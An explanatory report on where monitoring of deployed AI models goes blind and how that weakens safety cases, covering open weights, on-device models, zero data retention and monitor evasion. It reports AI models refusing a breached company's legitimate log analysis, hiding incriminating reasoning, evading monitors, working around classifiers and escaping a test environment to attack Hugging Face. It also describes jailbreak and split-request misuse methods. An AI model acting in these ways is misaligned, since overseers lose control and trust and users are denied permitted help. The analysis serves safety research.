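# Where deployment monitoring cannot see, and what that does to AI safety cases

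## Deployment monitoring, safety cases and kinds of blind spot

Deployment monitoring means collecting and examining records of how an AI system behaves and what people do with it once it is in use. Developers test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before releasing them. These models write text and increasingly act through software tools. The tests are limited because developers choose the prompts, a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Monitoring partly makes up for these limits. It also supplies material for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

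Deployment monitoring and safety cases both began outside AI. The US Food and Drug Administration follows the effects of medicines after they go on sale, a comparison that Stein and Dunlop draw in *Safe beyond sale* (2024), and nuclear engineers were writing safety cases decades before anyone considered writing them for chatbots. But people can copy a language model, resell it, build it into other products and run it inside long chains of other software, and the company that made the model has no record of much of that use. A safety argument that relies on monitoring therefore relies on incomplete information, and its strength depends on what is missing.

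### Who watches, and what they can see

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants to identify obstacles to monitoring. It defines the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not. A model that only the developer's own staff use can therefore count as deployed. The definition also includes field studies and repeated testing, whereas the safety arguments at issue here rest mostly on examining records of actual use. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Security is the closest to the concerns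 of a safety case because it covers both deliberate misuse and deceptive behaviour by the model.

A developer usually monitors a deployed model in several ways at once. The method closest to the user is the blocking classifier, a detector that stops a request or a reply in real time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a set of language models that the company trained to read its main model's inputs and outputs and to block help with biological weapons while letting ordinary biology through. A blocking classifier runs while the user waits and adds to the cost of each exchange, so it has to be quick and fairly cheap.

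Offline monitoring is the review of stored records after the event, often only a sample of them. Because no user is waiting, the developer can run slower and better detectors. However, it cannot intervene right away, and it can review only the records that its retention rules and privacy commitments allow. Anthropic uses offline review partly to check its classifiers, by counting how often they missed harmful exchanges and how often they blocked innocent ones. OpenAI describes similar layers for its model GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals first, then classifiers around the model, then offline detection.

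Account-level review follows a user, or a group of users, across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company's investigators worked on between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage operator had built a workflow that rewrote the operator's malware whenever a security product recognised it, and investigators identified more than 20 organisations among the operator's targets. They could not have learned all of this from one exchange.

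Incident reports reach the developer from outside its logs. Anthropic lists an email address for users, payments to researchers who find ways around its safeguards, and internal channels for staff, one of them anonymous. It also works with firms that search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get a model to drop its restrictions. Unlike every other source, incident reports can describe use that the developer has no record of, but they are patchy. Rao and colleagues note that each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what newspapers cover.

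No single party holds all this information. Stein and Dunlop describe it as divided among the hosts that make a model available, the companies that build applications on it, the people who use those applications, and the people affected by that use. A host may know which companies call its model but very little about what their customers ask. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described the same problem inside organisations. They could not see what third-party applications did with their data, or which colleagues were using AI tools on personal accounts. Logs were scattered across distributed systems, and there was no mature way to give software agents identifiers for tracking them. Privacy promises to business customers can also stop a company from sharing what it does know. One participant said that models whose parameters anyone can download are "harder to monitor and impossible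 to retract". The survey leaves open who should do the monitoring.

### A safety case in miniature

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the safety case entered British nuclear regulation in 1965 and spread from there to other industries. A safety case has three parts. The top claim states what is safe, for what use and where. The evidence is whatever the engineers have measured, tested or recorded. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues object when writers on AI leave out the argument and link test results directly to a claim.

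A hypothetical company wants to offer a chat assistant over the internet for six months. The top claim of its safety case is that the assistant will not give anyone substantial help in making a biological weapon in that time. The argument has two legs. The first is that a blocking classifier stops nearly every request for such help. The second is that if somebody gets past the classifier, reviewers will notice it in the stored conversations and close the hole within a week, which is too short to be of much use to a project that takes months. The premise about months is realistic, since the experts Anthropic consulted held that AI would contribute to such weapons mostly through repeated help over long periods. For the first leg, the company has red-teaming results from hired experts who spent weeks trying to defeat the classifier. For the second, it has a trial in which staff planted harmful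 conversations among the stored ones and timed the reviewers.

Suppose a tenth of the assistant's traffic comes from customers whose conversations the company does not store. This is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim in the safety case. In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind holds unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The company's classifier still runs on the unstored tenth, so the first leg of the case holds. The second leg has no evidence for that traffic, because reviewers cannot find a breach in conversations that were not stored.

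The company can narrow its top claim to exclude those customers. It can look for other evidence, perhaps by having the customers review their own logs. Or it can acknowledge that the doubt is unresolved and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. It may not leave the doubt unmentioned. Gohar and colleagues would have the company record the risk that remains after any remedy and the events that should prompt it to revisit the question.

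Real cases are much longer. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that has its safeguards attacked, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and uses the estimate in a quantitative model of how much the assistant helps a wrongdoer. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release and amount to saying that the tests found nothing bad. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and whose safety cases are kept up to date until they leave service. Monitoring could keep an AI safety case up to date in the same way, if the developer has decided beforehand which findings would change it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends one developer for stating that its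 safety cases may change after "post-market monitoring", but asks for more detail on what would make a change necessary.

### Three jobs for monitoring

In the miniature case, the purpose of monitoring was to stop harm. Other parts of a safety case may use monitoring to measure how often failures occur, or to find failures that nobody had foreseen. These uses have different requirements, so a gap that makes monitoring useless for one can have little effect on another.

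A monitor can stop harm only if it covers the relevant exchange and a person or program acts in time. Blocking classifiers act within the conversation. Offline review is slower. Anthropic, for example, aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of finding a jailbreak, depending on how serious it is. That is fast enough to stop a long project, but too slow when the answer to a single question is enough to cause the harm.

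Measurement doesn't have to be fast, but it needs a sample that resembles the whole and a detector with a known error rate. Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Mythos 5.1 that monitoring of internal use had caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with such checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure is useful, but it counts only the cases that monitoring caught among the completions it covered. It doesn't show how many cases monitoring missed or how often the behaviour occurred in unmonitored completions.

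Even an unrepresentative sample can reveal unforeseen failures, since a single case is enough to show that a kind of failure exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use by the company's own staff exposed unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and then restored limited access. It is harder to search for failures deliberately when nobody knows what they will look like. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) describes a method in which AI judges search stored ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether the model did something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. The search covered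 only users whose settings allow the company to use their data in this way, and it would presumably miss cases where the model helps with a crime and the user is pleased with the help.

This third job matters more because developers start from incomplete lists of possible misuses, and a detector built for a known danger will seldom find a new one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically write down the ways people might misuse their systems.

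In practice, a company can also do some of these jobs without the others. A company that stores nothing but still runs a blocking classifier can stop some harm, but it loses most of its ability to measure or discover. Anthropic, conversely, exempts some vetted customers, whose legitimate research overlaps with dangerous subjects, from certain classifier actions but still monitors their compliance, so it can observe use it has chosen not to block. Someone who knows only that a use "is monitored" therefore knows little about which of these jobs the monitoring does.

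### Five ways to lose sight of a failure

Here, a failure is any act by a user or the model that the developer would want to catch. A failure may leave no record that the party responsible for monitoring can use. This can happen when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, or when a contract requires the provider to delete each exchange immediately. A blind region is a part of a model's use from which the monitoring party gets no usable record.

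In other cases the record exists but nobody examines it. Reading everything is expensive, as participants told Rao and colleagues several times, and the expense grows as agents take on longer tasks. If a developer reads only a sample of its logs, investigators can still go back to the unread ones when a report comes in later, as long as the logs have been kept.

A detector may also examine the right record and fail to flag it, perhaps because the wording is unfamiliar or the user has disguised the request. Sometimes the model itself is the cause. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It also found that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to.

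In some failures, no single record is harmful on its own. A person might split a dangerous project into twenty harmless-looking questions and ask the model from five accounts. Each question correctly passes inspection, and the harm is visible only when they are read together. OpenAI noticed the same pattern in its long-running model, whose individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. The company responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence, which helps as long as one party has all of it.

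A monitor can also detect a failure that nobody can trace to a user. Anthropic describes criminals who stole access keys for AI services from their victims' software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Tracing a stolen key leads first to its rightful owner. Cancelling the key stops those requests, but the thief can return with another.

Blind regions and detector misses need entirely different remedies. Developers can study misses by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the detector flags, or by having a slower, better detector reread a sample. In a blind region, they have no records to use for either procedure, and a better detector doesn't help. Blind regions can also shrink while misses become more common. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using activity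 in the model's external deployment. This increased the share of use that OpenAI sees, but OpenAI had also found Astra harder to monitor.

Gaps also differ in whether anyone knows about them. A provider that signs contracts forbidding it to store prompts knows that it has a blind region and can usually say how much traffic falls inside. It can list the gap in the safety case as a defeater and address it. Nobody can do this for a gap they are unaware of, such as a logging fault or a new product that never got connected to the monitor. It also matters who knows. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. Readers outside the company had no way to allow for this until it published its Risk Report in August 2026, on which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is based. Known gaps can also close, so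 any figure for how much a developer sees needs a date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, reports that the company extended offline monitoring to most other forms of its internal use of frontier agents.

### From failures to flags

Three quantities determine how much an offline monitor catches. Coverage is the share of all use whose records reach the monitor at all. The sampling rate is the share of those records that the monitor examines. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags when it sees them. Multiplied together they give a rough yield:

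share of failures caught = coverage × sampling rate × sensitivity

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 failures in a month. Records of 80% of its use reach the monitor, which examines a random 10% of them with a detector that flags 90% of the failures it sees. The monitor then catches 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072 of the failures, or 72 of the 1,000, and misses 928. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99% would increase the number caught to about 79, while examining every record with the original detector would increase it to 720. Better sampling and detection could not raise that number above 800, because the monitor receives no records of the other 200 failures.

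Two of the five kinds of blindness don't fit the formula well. When harm comes from a combination of records, a detector that reads them one at a time has a sensitivity near zero, however well it scores on ordinary tests. The formula also counts a failure as caught even if nobody can trace it to the person responsible, who carries on.

The first factor has a deeper problem. The multiplication is exact if each factor describes the failures themselves: the share of failures that leave a record, the share of those that the monitor examines, and the share of those that it flags. Developers rarely know the share of failures that leave a record, so they substitute the share of all traffic that does. This assumes that coverage does not vary with how harmful the use is, and the same assumption is needed for the sampling rate and for sensitivity. Random sampling makes the assumption true for the sampling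 rate, but nothing does so for coverage or sensitivity.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 failures are severe, and that the people behind them prefer channels without records, so only 20 of the 100 leave a record. Everything else stays the same.

| | All failures | Severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the month | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Leave a record | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| Examined | 80 | 2 | 78 |
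| Flagged, on average | 72 | 1.8 | 70.2 |

The total is still 72, so the headline figure would not alert the developer. But the developer catches only 1.8 severe failures a month, instead of the seven the formula predicts. If it estimates the number of severe failures by dividing 1.8 by 0.072, it will get 25, a quarter of the actual number. A developer can also overestimate the total. If it picks out suspicious conversations for review, as Sheahan's judges do with worsening moods, it will examine a larger share of the failures than of the traffic as a whole, and its estimate will be too high if it treats the selection as random.

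Engineers cannot work without simplifications like this. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask that a safety case identify its idealisations and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption of even coverage may well be true enough for the model's careless mistakes, since there is no reason to expect them to cluster in unmonitored places. It is much harder to defend for deliberate misuse, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to choose a channel that keeps no record.

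## Open weights and on-device models

Someone who wants to leave no record can run a model at home. A language model consists of a fairly short program and its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The main source is Hugging Face, a website that held more than three million public models of all kinds by December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report.

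### What a developer gives up

Suppose somebody downloads a company's open-weight model from Hugging Face to a desktop computer, then unplugs the network cable. Every prompt and reply stays on that machine. Hugging Face has a record of the download, but the company has no usage records, so it cannot review conversations, follow an account or check old logs when a report comes in.

A company that releases a model's weights also loses its blocking classifier. It may publish one as a separate program with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external safeguards trivial to disable. Refusals that the developer trained into the model remain after it is downloaded, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of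 new examples. Even when a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A company also cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not change the copies they already had.

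Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses track of how users change the model. They fine-tune it, average its weights with those of another model, or store the weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. People have fine-tuned thousands of the text models in circulation specifically to disable safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to show the damage. The developer's test results for the published model may therefore not apply to the versions people are running.

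A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce against people the developer cannot see. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to downstream users.

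When a company releases a model's weights, it cannot calculate its monitoring coverage, the share of all conversations with the model that it records, because it does not know how many take place on other people's machines. Suppose the company also runs the model on its own servers and records ten million conversations a day there. Coverage is 91% if people hold another million a day on their own machines, but only 10% if they hold 90 million.

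### Three arrangements that look alike

Many users of open-weight models do not run them locally. The largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer, so hosting companies run them on servers and sell access. The host can log prompts, filter them and cut off a customer, but it is usually not the developer. The developer learns nothing about what the host's customers do unless its contract with the host provides for it. A customer turned away by one host can take the same weights to another host or to a rented server.

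Some developers sell access to their open models themselves, so they have records of how some people use them. Generalising from those records would be risky, because those users chose the developer's own service when they could have run the same model privately.

The reverse arrangement is a closed model on the user's own device. Google's small model Gemini Nano runs on Android phones, inside a system service called AICore, and in the Chrome browser. In its 2025 documentation for app developers, Google says that AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing a request. In that year's Chrome documentation, Google told web developers that using the model sends no data to Google or any third party once the browser has downloaded it. The app or website that wrote the prompt still has it and may send it anywhere.

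Apple's devices handle what they can with a small local model and send harder requests to Apple's servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's security documentation, these servers use a request only to answer it, do not keep it afterwards, and give Apple's staff no way to read it. Apple does collect some information about requests from users who have agreed to share analytics. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how the company learns which custom emoji are popular. Apple queries participating devices about whether they have seen a particular fragment of a request, and the devices add random noise to their answers, so that Apple can detect trends across many answers while learning very little from any single one.

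In a simplified version of such a method, each of 100,000 devices answers truthfully half the time and otherwise answers yes or no by the toss of a coin. If a share *f* of the devices has seen the fragment, the expected share of yes answers is *f*/2 + 1/4, so Apple could estimate *f* by subtracting a quarter and doubling the result. For a rare fragment, chance alone would move that estimate up or down by about 0.27 percentage points, or some 270 devices. Apple could therefore clearly detect a request made by 20,000 people but not one made by ten. That is the right result if the aim is privacy, but a safety case about severe misuse is concerned with requests that rare.

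Even so, Apple and Google keep more control than a developer who publishes weights. They can replace a faulty model through an update, they choose the filters built around it, and they know which versions they have shipped. A determined user may copy the weights off the device, which makes the model effectively open. But models that fit on a phone are small, so severe misuse is less of a worry than with the large models that need a server.

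| | Open weights, run locally | Open weights, hosted | Closed model on a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could record prompts | The user | The host | The user, and the app that sent the prompt |
| Who can block a request | The user | The host | The vendor, through built-in filters, and the app |
| When a fix takes effect | If the user downloads it | When the host installs it | With the next update |
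| Who knows the version in use | The user | The host | The vendor, for devices that report it |

### What outsiders can still count

Downloads are the usual substitute for usage figures. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 prominent open language models and put their cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Nearly half were downloads of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files counts as a download. A test system that fetches a model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year even if nobody uses the model, while a company that copies the weights once and serves a million customers adds one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge errors in both directions, but find that downloads correlate strongly with the other adoption data they could get.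 The counts are therefore a fair guide to which models are popular, but a poor guide to how much people use them.

Download totals also depend on who counts them. In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than three billion Qwen downloads, while Hugging Face's statistics showed 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to Darth Sahara's article for a Russian technology site, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), whose researchers had access to Hugging Face's deduplicated internal records, warns that the public figures are less precise.

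A more serious difficulty is that most downloads are of models that hardly matter to a safety case. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, states that 85.6% of the 2.96 million public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters made up 83% of downloads to date and those with over 100 billion made up 1%. The largest models are generally the most capable, so a developer worried about help with weapons would look mainly at that 1%, where a single download by a hosting company can represent a very large amount of use.

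Public derivatives, the altered versions that people upload for others, give some idea of what happens to a model after its release. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By December the count was above 170,000, which fits that pace. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the Qwen team's own figure in August was over 300,000. Counts depend heavily on the definition of a derivative. Lambert and Brand rely on a label in which the uploader names the parent model, and they exclude versions that were only repackaged for home computers and anything with five downloads or fewer. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model can leave the label blank to hide its origin, and altered versions that are kept private appear in no count. Some uploads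 also no longer reflect a person's decision, since software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026.

Hosting companies know far more, but they publish little of it. The most widely cited figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts and ranks models by how much text they process. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of OpenRouter's top ten models in August 2026 had open weights, and notes that some of these numbers cover only traffic routed through the service. The rankings measure how much text each model processed, not its content. Mozilla also surveyed developers, of whom 79% reported using open models and 71% closed ones. Surveys of this kind do reach people who run models privately, but very few respondents will report using a model to commit a crime.

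Internet scans can find some of the machines running open-weight models. Popular programs for running models at home can also answer requests over a network, and a careless owner may leave them reachable from the whole internet. A researcher who contacts many internet addresses can recognise these programs by their replies and often get a list of the installed models. This gives a minimum number of exposed servers on the day of the scan. It leaves out computers behind an ordinary home router or company firewall, and the scan doesn't show what anyone has asked the models.

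For local use, incident reports are often the only evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues cite findings, from the Internet Watch Foundation among others, that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These findings came from the images and the people who traded them, since no developer had logs of their production. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* also notes that offline use on a person's own device leaves few if any opportunities for moderation or detection. Such reports prove that a harm occurs, but calculating its rate would require knowing how many cases went unreported and how much the models were used in total.

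### How far open models lag behind

How much this matters for severe risks depends on what open models can do. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, and Hugging Face, in its autumn report, estimates two to five months. Earlier research quoted by Casper and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months.

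The lag differs greatly between subjects, which an average does not show. On one software engineering test in the Hugging Face report, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, and the leading model solved 74%. On a test of scientific work, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, most of the other open models scored below 10%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

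*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that part of the difference may come from hosts that serve open models in degraded form. If the correction applied in full to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months. That would still be short compared with the years over which a safety case is meant to be kept up to date. A developer that monitors its closed model closely can expect people to have an unmonitored model about as capable within a year, except perhaps in the sciences. How much this should count against the developer depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what is possible without it.

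### Tracing models after release

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open weights. Most concern what a developer does before release, such as filtering training data and testing how the model behaves after deliberate tampering. Three concern monitoring after release: how to make watermarks that survive changes to the model, how to trace on a large scale which models descend from which, and how to prove in practice how somebody trained a model.

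The best-known kind of watermark marks the text a model writes. At every step, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary in two, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. If half of all words are favoured, unmarked text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 200 words, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. A passage with 130 favoured words is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 passages. That is persuasive evidence about one suspicious document, but a search of 100 million unmarked web pages at the same threshold would still produce over a thousand false alarms.

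This method usually fails with open weights, because the software that runs the model does the nudging, and users can run the model without that step. Developers can instead build the mark into the weights, either by training the model to respond in a peculiar way to certain inputs or by adding a faint pattern to the weights directly. Such marks are harder to remove, but evaluations that Casper and colleagues cite found that watermarks for attributing text can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or storage at lower precision, all of which people do for ordinary reasons. Some patterns in the weights are more durable, but they remain vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs, and to attackers who combine several methods.

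Fingerprinting needs no preparation by the developer. A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's, while models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights, so a statistical test can determine whether two models share an origin. Researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone in this way. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but tracing every model on a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. Checking each upload against a few dozen popular parents would be more manageable, although it would miss descendants of other models. Tracing models that combine several parents remains a largely unsolved problem, as does tracing models whose ancestry someone has deliberately disguised. Most of these tests also require the suspect model's weights, which its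 owner may not provide. More recently, researchers have tried to infer ancestry from a model's answers alone.

Proof of training would use cryptography to let a developer, or anyone further down the supply chain, show how it trained a model without revealing the training data. It could show, for instance, that it left out a certain kind of harmful data. This currently takes too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters. Existing methods are also far better at verifying simple facts, such as whether a dataset was used, than at verifying a subtle safety procedure.

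Even if watermarks, fingerprints and proof of training all worked perfectly, they would restore only a little of the monitoring that a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A watermark could link a harmful text to a model, but only after somebody had found the text. Fingerprints could show which public models descend from the original, and so correct the counts of derivatives. Proof of training could expose a false claim about a model's past. None of these tools would record prompts, so the developer still could not see a conversation that never leaves a laptop. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such tools in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and several popular image and video generators, though a developer may use a tool without writing about it. Technical researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ranked the available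 measures using their best guesses. Two that they consider among the most important, curating the training data and giving auditors full access to the model, are applied before release.

A developer can also gather evidence before it publishes a model's weights. In a staged release, it first offers the model on its own servers, perhaps to a small group, and watches what people do. Intermediate options include keeping some layers of the model on the server or encrypting the whole model. So far, attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld portions, and the encryption schemes are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer let users fine-tune the model freely while it is still on the developer's servers, because users who aren't blocked have little reason to hide what they are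 doing. This seems optimistic, since someone planning serious misuse can wait until the weights are published.

### The value of private use

People often use open models for the same privacy that prevents monitoring. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated a July 2026 attack in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but commercial American models refused to process them because the logs contained working attack code. Staff solved the problem by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on a machine they controlled. Stan points out that the story suits a company whose business is hosting open models. But it is a clear case of safeguards obstructing the victim of an attack.

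Most benefits of open weights and on-device models are everyday ones. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Hugging Face (2026) notes that governments can adapt a model to local data under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware. A hospital or law firm may have no lawful way to send its files to an outside company, but it can run a model on its own hardware. Nothing about these uses suggests wrongdoing, and any rule that forced these users' conversations into a central log would create its own risks.

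Open weights also let outsiders study the models. At the latest editions of three leading machine learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to the Hugging Face report. Researchers can look inside an open-weight model, retrain it and attack it in ways that a paid service doesn't permit, and they need nobody's permission to publish what they find. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Such research partly substitutes for monitoring, since a university laboratory may well discover a kind of failure the developer never thought to look for, but it cannot measure how often that failure happens on other people's computers.

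## Zero data retention, cloud platforms and resellers

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers may still be unable to see how people use the model. It may promise a business customer zero data retention (ZDR), meaning it keeps no record of the customer's prompts or the model's replies, or it may sell the model through a cloud company that holds the records instead. When customers go through a reseller, the developer has records but doesn't know whose they are.

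ZDR is narrower than its name suggests, and the limits of what it hides from monitoring are fairly clear. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of what business customers send to its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers must apply for ZDR, and they can turn it on for some projects and not others. Several features, such as file storage and fine-tuning, may still store data under ZDR. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them as the law requires.

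### What one request cannot show

Blocking classifiers still run on each request under ZDR, and the provider discards the text afterwards. They can catch anything visible within one exchange, so a plain request for help with a weapon is as easy to block for a ZDR customer as for anyone else. They can also cover much of a long session, because software that calls a language model usually resends the earlier turns with each new one.

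When someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, the project can be detected only by comparing many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions may be preparation for an attack.

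Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose a classifier has an independent 99% chance of blocking each variation. Out of 300 variations, three get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A provider could notice this without the text by counting each account's blocked requests, since about 297 in an afternoon would stand out. This weakens the case for storing prompts to catch best-of-N attacks, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

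Counting fails when no request looks bad enough to block. Suppose one account in a million belongs to somebody preparing an attack, and each of ten conversations is five times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. A single conversation raises the odds to only five in a million, far too low to justify a closer look. If the ten conversations are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million, making the odds roughly ten to one that the account belongs to an attacker. If the attacker spreads the conversations evenly across five accounts, the odds for each account reach only 25 in a million.

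Assuming independence makes this method look better than it is. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, may ask all ten questions in a working week. The conversations then share an innocent explanation, so the true odds are much lower. Someone who knows the customer's business can often recognise this at once, which is a reason to involve the customer in the review.

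Stored records also help detect stolen access keys. A thief's requests may look ordinary but differ from anything the key's owner has sent, and a monitor can detect the difference only if it has some record of the owner's past use. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In 2026 the leading companies disagreed about how much to retain and who should hold it.

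### The retention dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic ended zero data retention for both models. It or its cloud partners would store all prompts and replies for 30 days, then delete them unless automated systems had flagged them or the law required otherwise. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text. If the automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

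In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Thirty days is still too short for some cases. If a bioweapon project relies on repeated help over a year, the early requests are deleted before the later ones arrive, unless they were flagged.

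Many businesses objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Their reasons had much to do with duties to other people. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, a bank's may contain information that could move a share price, and a drug company's may contain safety reports about patients. Rules often limit who may read such documents, and even a trustworthy reviewer at an AI company doesn't qualify. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another vendor store its data must also notify its own customers and update its contracts.

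Agents strengthen the case for privacy, because an agent working through a company's files for days passes far more of them to the model than an employee typing questions would. A month of such records would also be worth stealing. Many of the objectors already monitored their own staff for misuse, and they told Anthropic they wanted help monitoring agents too.

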